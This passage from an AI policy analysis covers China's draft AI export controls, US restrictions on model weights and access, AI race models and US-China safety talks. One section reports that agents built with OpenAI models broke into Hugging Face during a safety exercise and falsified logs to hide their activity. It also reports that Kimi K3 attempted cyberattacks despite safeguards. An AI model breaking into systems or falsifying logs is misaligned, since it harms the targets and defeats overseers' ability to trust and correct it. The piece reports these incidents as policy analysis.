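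The parameter threshold fits Chinese models better than a compute threshold, which can miss a strong model. Many Chinese models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small part of their network for each token and so need less training compute than their size suggests. Four Chinese models had exceeded 2 trillion parameters by late October: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. A lab could avoid the parameter threshold by building a model just below it, but that would probably have drawbacks. Alibaba plans models with 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters.

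The top-ten condition is the vaguest. The draft does not name a ranking organisation, and a model could qualify on one narrow measure. Because there are five measures, even a single organisation's top-ten lists could include up to 50 different models. Usage is an especially awkward test because a new model has no users until its developer releases it, so a lab might learn that its model meets the condition only after foreigners have downloaded it.

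### Do the thresholds and the data condition combine?

The draft also restricts models trained on "important data", which China's internet regulator broadly defines as information whose leak could endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public safety. Models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category, are on the prohibited list.

Press reports differ on how the data condition relates to the three thresholds. *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, describes a restricted model as one trained on important data that also has at least 2 trillion parameters or a top-ten ranking. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) lists important training data, parameter count and ranking as separate grounds for control.

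The Chinese text supports Shivam's reading. Jincheng Tongda & Neal treat important data and core model technology as subject to separate controls, and explain that an exemption from the data controls does not exempt a model from the technology controls. A very large model would therefore need a licence even if its developer used no important data, and a small model could need one because of its data.

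The data condition has two exemptions. One is for important data that anyone can legally obtain from public sources. The other applies when important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data. The important data must also not have substantially improved core research capabilities in its field, and the developer must take safety precautions and prevent the model from reproducing it. If regulators measure the share in tokens, a model trained on 30 trillion tokens could include up to 30 billion tokens of important data. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because Chinese labs rarely describe their training data in detail.

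The condition can apply even if the data never leaves China. A company that trained a model on sensitive industrial records in Shanghai and sent only the weights to a customer in Dubai might still need a licence.

### Would Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro need licences?

| Condition | Kimi K3 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10^26 FLOP | Not known to meet it | Not known to meet it |
| At least 2 trillion parameters | Yes, 2.8 trillion | No, 1.6 trillion |
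| Global top ten | Yes; third on the Artificial Analysis index in July | Possibly, on usage; DeepSeek's models received about a quarter of OpenRouter's requests in one October week |
| Trained on important data | Unknown | Unknown |
| Weights already public | Yes | Yes |

Kimi K3 meets the parameter condition, so its core technology would be restricted. V4-Pro falls below that threshold and would probably be covered only if it ranked highly. But neither model's published weights would need a licence, because the draft exempts technology that has entered the public domain through open release or academic papers. Moonshot would still need a licence to export unpublished training code or checkpoints for Kimi K3.

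ChinaTalk points out that this exemption gives labs a reason to publish before the final rule takes effect. Z.ai may miss that deadline with GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters and may not arrive until 2027.

### The registration duty and the first exporters

One part of Announcement 48 is already in force. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register any listed technology with MOFCOM before sending it abroad. The requirement also covers exports that were already under way on that date, and it lasts until the revised catalogue takes effect. Exporters must judge for themselves whether it applies.

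A company has to register when it transfers ownership of a listed technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control. MOFCOM can add other cases. The rule on foreign control would cover a deal like Meta's purchase of Manus. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the catalogue that came with an interim registration system. It thinks MOFCOM wants better data before it decides which technologies need a licence.

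Registration is not the same as asking for permission, and the first cases suggest that it can be quick. On 22 October, six days after the duty began, a social media account run by the state broadcaster reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and had completed open-source releases and overseas licensing, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. But the account had an interest in making the system look easy, and it didn't report how long either company waited or what it had to disclose.

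The consultation ended on 15 November. By early December MOFCOM was not known to have published a final catalogue. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (2026) still described the changes as proposed in *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies*, posted on 3 December, although it may have written the article earlier. Open releases continued in the meantime. On 1 December DeepSeek published its DeepInfer software, which is close to the kind of efficiency technology on the draft list.

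### Different rules for different ways of selling a model

The proposed treatment depends mainly on whether the technology leaves China. The table is based on MOFCOM's answers to reporters' questions (2026) and Jincheng Tongda & Neal's analysis, and assumes the model meets one of the conditions for control.

| What the Chinese developer does | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets foreigners use the model through an app, a website or an interface for other software | Outside the controls |
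| Puts a lightweight version on phones or computers abroad | Outside the controls |
| Publishes new weights | Automatic licence |
| Runs the model in its own data centre abroad | Automatic licence |
| Gives weights privately to a foreign customer | Ordinary licence |

A lab could therefore give its weights to everyone more easily than it could sell them to one foreign company. This makes sense if Beijing wants to support open-source AI while monitoring private transfers of valuable technology, but less so as a way to keep dangerous abilities from criminals, who can download a public model. MOFCOM lists both safety and openness as aims of the policy, and has promised extra help for exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization.

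MOFCOM says automatic licensing lets companies export almost immediately after filing. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute quoted by Shivam, says it is unclear what this will mean in practice. He also thinks the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships in which global cloud companies host the most capable Chinese models. Z.ai, for example, already offers its models through Amazon's cloud.

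The treatment of foreign data centres may favour large companies. MOFCOM's examples of automatic licensing include centres that Chinese companies build and operate themselves. Moonshot rents from overseas providers, so it might need an ordinary licence to move an unpublished model to a rented cluster. The wording allows for other low-risk arrangements, and the final rule could extend automatic licensing to rented centres. If it doesn't, China's controls would add to the pressure Moonshot already faces from the American rule on rented chips.

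### American controls on weights and access

The United States tried a general control on weights before China did. The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Close allies had exceptions, while countries under American arms embargoes faced strict limits, according to Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025). The rule took effect on 13 January with a 120-day grace period. The Trump administration rescinded it in May, around the end of that period, so there is almost no evidence of how the weight controls would have worked.

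The rule's threshold was also 10^26 FLOP, which no released Chinese model reaches. Grok 4's training run was five times that size, so the threshold would have covered American frontier models.

The Commerce Department went further in one respect on 12 June 2026, when it ordered Anthropic to restrict access to its Fable 5 and Mythos models. In April Anthropic had given selected organisations early access to an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, for defensive work, because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. A trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce authorities described the June order as a ban on foreigners using the models. The bulletin's 6 July issue reported that the department had revoked the order, so it lasted less than four weeks.

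The American order and the Chinese draft restrict almost opposite things. Anthropic keeps its weights on servers it controls, so foreign customers were only sending questions and receiving answers, which China's draft explicitly allows. American officials could act quickly because they had one company to deal with, and Anthropic could restore access afterwards. Beijing could not do the same with Kimi K3 because its weights are already public.

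The speed of the order gives foreign companies another reason to keep a Chinese open-weight model as a backup.

### Distillation needs a different rule

Controls on weights do not stop distillation, which needs only a model's answers. Anthropic wants Congress to act. A law could make unauthorised distillation an offence, or direct the government to punish companies that do it, for example by restricting their access to American goods.

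Enforcement would be difficult because each request from a company distilling a model can look like an ordinary programming question, and the pattern appears only across thousands or millions of requests. Anthropic can see those patterns better than any government agency. Unofficial resellers also make it hard to prove who received the answers. A law would probably help most by encouraging American developers to share evidence with each other and with the government. It would not recover data that Chinese labs have already collected.

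China's draft leaves the same gap, because a foreign lab could distil a restricted Chinese model by paying to use it online, as Chinese labs distil Claude.

### Who is delayed when a developer withholds a model?

Withholding a model's weights delays people only until they can get a similar ability another way. A government agency with its own strong laboratory may lose very little time, while a criminal group or a small hospital may have to wait for the next open model. UK AISI's estimate of four to seven months for cybersecurity is a rough guide to that wait, which can be longer after a big jump in capability.

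Delay is useful if defenders can fix flaws before attackers exploit them. Suppose attackers get a model in month A and need a months to turn it into a working attack, while defenders get it in month D and need d months to find and fix their flaws. The defenders are exposed for:

months exposed = (D + d) − (A + a), or zero if the result is negative

In an example with invented numbers, attackers need one month and defenders need two. If the developer withholds the model, an equally capable open model appears after five months, but a hostile state's own lab matches the withheld model after one.

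| What the developer does | Exposure to criminals | Exposure to the hostile state |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the weights now | 1 month | 1 month |
| Withholds the model from everyone | 1 month, starting five months later | 5 months |
| Gives defenders access now and withholds it from others | None | None |

Withholding the model from everyone delays the criminals' attacks but does not shorten the period of exposure. It leaves defenders worse off against the hostile state, which gets a similar model four months before they do. Giving defenders early access works much better in both cases, which is the reasoning behind Anthropic's April programme.

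One problem with early access is deciding who counts as a defender. A selected bank or software company gets a head start, but a small water utility probably doesn't. The utility might use a closed model online instead, unless it can't send sensitive data to an outside company or its country loses access. The June order could have cut off foreign defenders, while a foreign intelligence agency with its own models would have lost less.

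The Open Secure AI Alliance, which Nvidia launched in July 2026 with Microsoft, IBM and others, argues that security teams need models they can inspect and run on their own computers. Nvidia would profit from wider use of open models, but the argument is sound for defenders who have no access to the best closed ones. The argument is weaker when a model is far better at cyberattacks than anything already public and defenders need months to prepare, because publishing the model gives it to attackers and defenders at the same time.

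### How the rules would change the spread of capabilities

China's draft would change little at first. Models that foreigners have already downloaded would stay available, online services would continue, and new open releases would receive automatic licences. Private transfers of weights and partnerships with foreign cloud companies would probably slow the most.

The effect would be larger if MOFCOM stopped approving open releases automatically. If it took two months to review each leading model, foreigners who rely on Chinese open weights would be about eight or nine months behind the American frontier instead of six or seven. They could still use the models through Chinese online services during the review, but they would have to send their data to a Chinese company.

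A slow review could also hurt China's own labs, which build on each other's published work. A lab can't limit openly published weights to Chinese users, so if MOFCOM held back DeepSeek's next model for two months, Z.ai and Moonshot would have to wait too, unless the labs found a way to share it inside China. This gives Beijing a reason to approve models quickly while Chinese labs are behind. That reason would weaken if a Chinese lab took the lead and American companies had more to learn from its releases.

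American rules on weights would have less effect on everyday business, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already keep their best models closed. Such rules would matter mainly for weights stored in foreign data centres and for companies such as Amazon and Nvidia that publish models. Restrictions on access would affect far more people. If Washington imposed them often, foreign customers would have more reason to choose Chinese open models, and those customers would be especially exposed if Beijing later tightened its own licensing.

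## Would fewer Chinese developers make the race safer?

Having fewer Chinese developers would probably make the race only slightly safer, and could make it more dangerous if mergers produced a much stronger rival to the American leaders. In a well-known model of an AI race, danger usually grows with the number of competitors, but it also depends on how closely matched the leaders are and how hostile they are to each other. Relations between Washington and Beijing probably matter more than the number of Chinese labs.

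### A race in which teams cut safety

A company that expects a large reward for finishing first may cut safety work to save time. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) turned this idea into a simple mathematical model.

1. Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
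3. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI.
4. That AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures hostility. At e = 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose lab A has a capability of 0.8, lab B has 0.6, and both know this. If both chose complete safety, A would win without any danger. But B could then overtake A by cutting its own safety below 0.8, so A has to cut too. With e = 1, the cuts continue until B's safety reaches zero. B's score is then 0.6, which A can match with a safety level of 0.2. In the model, A still wins, but with an 80% chance of disaster.

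When the teams are less hostile to each other, they stop cutting safety earlier. With e = 0.5, suppose A has reduced its safety to 0.4. To win, B would have to reduce its own safety to 0.2, and winning would then be worth 0.2 to B. Letting A win is also worth 0.2 to B (0.4 × 0.5), so B gains nothing by cutting further. A therefore wins with a safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. At e = 0.2, A can keep complete safety. In general, when everyone knows everyone's capability, the winner's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

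### When do more teams raise the danger?

The table applies the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to teams with e = 0.5. A higher µ means skill matters more and cutting safety matters less.

| What each team knows | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 4, two teams | µ = 4, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 72% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
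| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 12% | 27% |

More teams usually mean more danger. When capabilities are public, a larger group is more dangerous because it is more likely to include a team close behind the leader. The exception is in the middle row, where teams know only their own capability. There, the weak teams take the big risks, and when skill matters a lot, a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one.

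If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, the race is never more dangerous than in the other cases, because a team that doesn't know where it stands can't tell when it needs to take risks. Real AI labs are closest to the bottom row, since they test each other's models within days of release. Armstrong and colleagues add, however, that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

These averages can mislead when applied to a merger. The table's two-team race draws two new capabilities at random, whereas a merger of existing Chinese labs doesn't change the American leader's capability and may strengthen the Chinese runner-up. Suppose an American lab has a capability of 0.8, three Chinese labs each have 0.5, and e = 1. The winner's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If the Chinese labs merge and pooling their chips raises their capability to 0.6, the chance of disaster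 rises to 80%, even though there are fewer teams. If the merger doesn't raise their capability, the chance of disaster stays at 70%.

The leader's closest rival may also be another American company. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) summarises an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that leading US labs are rarely more than a few months apart, while Chinese models are usually further behind. In this model, if capabilities are public, only the second team puts pressure on the first, so the number of Chinese labs would make no difference if the second team is American.

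### Followers, governments and open models

The 2013 model treats teams as independent, but Chinese labs learn from American ones. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower whose monthly progress is:

own research + 0.106 × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

At the start, the follower is six months behind and gets 81% of its progress from the second term. If the leader stops, the follower has less to learn each month as the gap closes. Copying alone would close half of the gap in about six and a half months, but never all of it. With its own research as well, the follower catches up after 12 months instead of six. The 12-month figure is an assumption rather than independent evidence, because Gan took it from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose the coefficients to produce it.

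A follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to catch up. Pooling China's chips would narrow the compute gap without closing it, so the United States would have less time to respond if it had slowed down.

Governments also affect how labs behave. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two countries that can either race towards superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost all economically relevant work) or pause. They assume racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Four situations are possible, depending on the gap between the countries, the advantage of winning, the harm from losing control and how uncertain it is that anyone can build superintelligence.

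| Situation | Leading country | Following country |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |
| Trust | Pauses if it trusts the other to pause | Pauses if it trusts the other to pause |
| Subversion | Pauses | Races |
| Preemption | Races | Races |

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how a pause can be in a country's own interest. Suppose winning is worth 1 and losing is worth 0, and two equal countries each have a 50% chance of winning if both pause. A country that races alone has a 90% chance of winning, but 15% of those wins end in a catastrophe worth −C. Racing alone is then worth 0.9 × (0.85 − 0.15C), compared with 0.5 for pausing. Racing is better only if C is less than about 2, or twice the value of winning. If losing were worth 0.3, racing would be better only if C were less than about 1.1.

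Leaders who believe the winner takes everything are therefore harder to persuade. President Trump has taken that position, saying "whoever wins AI, wins" (The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*). *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that such reasoning could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) questions the premise, arguing that nobody has explained how a small lead in frontier models would lead to military domination. Manufacturing, energy and alliances also affect a country's power.

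The number of labs matters more for open models. Armstrong and colleagues count only the winner's safety, but a lab in tenth place can also publish a dangerous model. If each lab independently had a 5% chance of doing so each year, the yearly chance that at least one would is about 40% with ten labs and 14% with three. This is the best safety argument for having fewer Chinese developers, although requiring labs to test models before release might reduce the risk without a merger.

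### What is known about safety at Chinese labs?

In a joint British and American test, the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks. Stronger safeguards might not have helped for long, because the model's weights are public.

Chinese labs also seem to spend less time testing finished models. ChinaTalk cites evidence that they tend to rush to release models, while Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models internal for months. As far as is known, the reported delays to DeepSeek's V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.5 were unrelated to safety testing.

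Money and staff are probably part of the reason. DeepSeek had about a twentieth of Anthropic's headcount at the end of 2025, according to Qian. If both assigned the same share of staff to safety, Anthropic would have 20 times as many people working on it. The price war makes safety staff harder to afford, especially at labs that lose money. In November, Anthropic said it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). Moonshot releases a major model about every six months, so a six-week delay would add a quarter to the usual interval, and its rivals could use that time to take its customers.

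But more money doesn't guarantee safe behaviour. One of the most serious known incidents of 2026 involved OpenAI, which has far more money than any independent Chinese lab. In July, about 700 agents built with its models broke into the model-sharing website Hugging Face during a safety exercise. They tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to Reuters reporting cited in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

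### Would a few state-linked labs be easier to control?

The Chinese government might find it easier to hold a few state-linked labs to an international agreement, because it would have fewer companies to instruct. But it already has great power over all the leading labs as their regulator, even without voting shares.

Having fewer Chinese developers would help foreign inspectors more than Beijing, because the inspectors would have fewer research teams to follow. Gan describes a plan by the AI Futures Project in which the United States and China pause frontier development from 2035 to 2040. Each country would declare its compute, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Merging China's labs would not by itself reduce the number of data centres to inspect, so inspectors would benefit most if a merged lab moved its training to a few large sites.

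In Gan's calculations, compute keeps growing during a pause, so a country that cheats can catch up faster the longer the pause lasts. In one example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it means the agreement never works.

Consolidation could make monitoring easier or harder. Fewer labs and sites might be easier to monitor. But a follower with as much compute as the leader would require about 2.7 times as much monitoring to deter cheating, because it could catch up quickly. A merger that combined management but not chips would therefore be easiest to monitor, though it would do the least to advance China's AI.

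A national laboratory would also be easier to direct towards military or other government goals. It would have less reason to publish, which would make it harder for foreign governments to test its models as they tested Kimi K3. Commercial rivals also have a reason to expose a competitor that breaks the rules. If a single state-linked lab broke an international agreement, the officials responsible for reporting the breach might be the ones who had ordered it.

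### What the United States and China agreed in September

The two governments discussed an official AI dialogue in May 2026, when Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, but did not formalise it, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Relations then worsened. On 8 September three US agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of malicious distillation campaigns, and said the Chinese government was probably aware of them. China called the accusation groundless.

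Officials nevertheless discussed AI later that month during trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid and constructive. On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the dialogue now existed and that he had proposed a system for reporting AI incidents that could threaten national security.

Trump and Xi then met in Washington. Their summit ended without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis*. But statements from the White House on 25 September and China's State Council a day later confirmed two steps, ChinaTechNews reported in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The governments would continue their dialogue, with another round no later than November, and set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The American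 statement uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI, but this does not mean the talks cover only future systems.

In November Bessent added that the two sides expected to share good practice for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that, as of 17 November, the next round of talks was still to come and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

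The channel needs domestic rules before it can work well. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, told VOA that each government would first have to make its AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree with the other on which ones to pass on. One likely reason to use the channel is an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country. Ten Chinese labs would send more reports than three, but one law could cover them all, so consolidation would help little here.

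US and Chinese defence officials separately held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. But Beijing suspended a military hotline in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. An AI channel could also be suspended when the two governments most need it.

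### How far can American labs slow down?

In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* called for AI companies to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up, which he calls pacing. His reasons were that since the summer AI had increasingly been helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement), and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown what badly behaved agents could do. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

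Amodei also argued that China limits how far American companies can slow down. If they slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects that had not slowed would pull ahead. For example, an American slowdown to half speed would use up a six-month lead in a year. He therefore wants stricter controls on chips and distillation to extend that lead. His argument is strongest if Chinese labs can progress on their own, or if a small lead in powerful AI would bring lasting military superiority.

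ChinaTalk argues that the lead would last longer than this, because Chinese labs would slow down too. If half of their progress comes from following American work, halving the speed of American labs would slow Chinese labs to about three-quarters of their present speed, and a six-month lead would last two years.

ChinaTalk considers two scenarios:

- **Limits on inputs.** The government restricts how much compute companies use, or how far they can use AI to automate research. American labs would lose part of their lead but probably not all of it, because each step in capability requires several times more compute. By the Institute for Progress's conversion of compute into time, giving up half of their compute would cost them only about three months.
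- **Delayed releases.** Companies keep developing models but test them for longer before release. If they held each model back for an extra six months, Chinese labs would also have to wait about six months longer to learn from it. The true gap might stay the same or even grow.

The second scenario would allow more testing before a model's public release, but companies could still use the model internally to build the next one. So the scenario would do little about recursive self-improvement, one of Amodei's main worries. The first scenario deals with that problem more directly but uses up more of the lead.

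ChinaTalk concludes that the United States does not necessarily need an agreement with China to regulate AI. In Gan's model, this holds only for a limited time. A leader that progresses more slowly than its follower can through its own research will eventually lose its lead unless it finishes first. Some domestic rules also raise global risk in the model, because they slow the leader late in the race and let the follower catch up when AI is already very powerful.

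Qian asks how large a lead would be enough, which Amodei's argument leaves open. People in Washington told Qian that the United States needed a bigger lead before it could slow down comfortably, but nobody could name a figure. Without one, any lead can seem too small, and the government can keep postponing regulation. Qian also argues that China would still lack advanced chips during a slowdown, so many of its supposed advantages, such as electricity and raw data, would not let it overtake the United States.

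The answer depends on how long the slowdown lasts. If Chinese labs fell to half speed while US labs stopped advancing the frontier, a six-month lead would allow a halt of about a year. That is the low end of Amodei's range of one to two years, and a two-year halt would require a lead of about 12 months. Either lead would last longer if US labs slowed down instead of stopping. These figures are rough, but someone who asks for a larger lead can make a similar estimate of how much time it should provide.

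At the end of November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed legislation with five elements, including outside testing and speed limits. One of the five would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still opposes a full pause. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who thinks the proposal is too weak and wants to ban AI that people cannot control.

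According to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", a term for companies shaping regulation to suit themselves. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, similarly argues in Freedom Bunker's report that large AI companies can afford the lawyers that complex rules require and can help write those rules, while newcomers cannot. Le Pogam also worries that nobody would control the officials with the power to stop a model.

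Another objection, which Leavy (2026) makes in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, is that a slowdown would simply help China. This objection is most convincing if Chinese labs could keep advancing without American models to learn from. ChinaTalk also doubts that the revenue American companies lost would necessarily go to Chinese ones.

Beijing objects to the plan for nearly the opposite reason. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its labs short of chips, so Beijing has some reason to doubt what it would gain. The New Indian Express argues that China would join a pause only if it became more afraid of losing control of AI, and that restricting its chips would not increase that fear.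 But the size of the gap also matters in the game that Roussel and colleagues describe, so chip controls could still influence China's choice.

It is hard to tell from the companies' behaviour whether the charge of regulatory capture is true. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported Amodei's September proposal, but they might have done so because they were worried or because they expected to benefit. The waiting period would hurt the company with the strongest model most, which counts against the charge. Audits and risk assessments would be hardest on smaller developers, unless the law applied only to companies that train the largest models.
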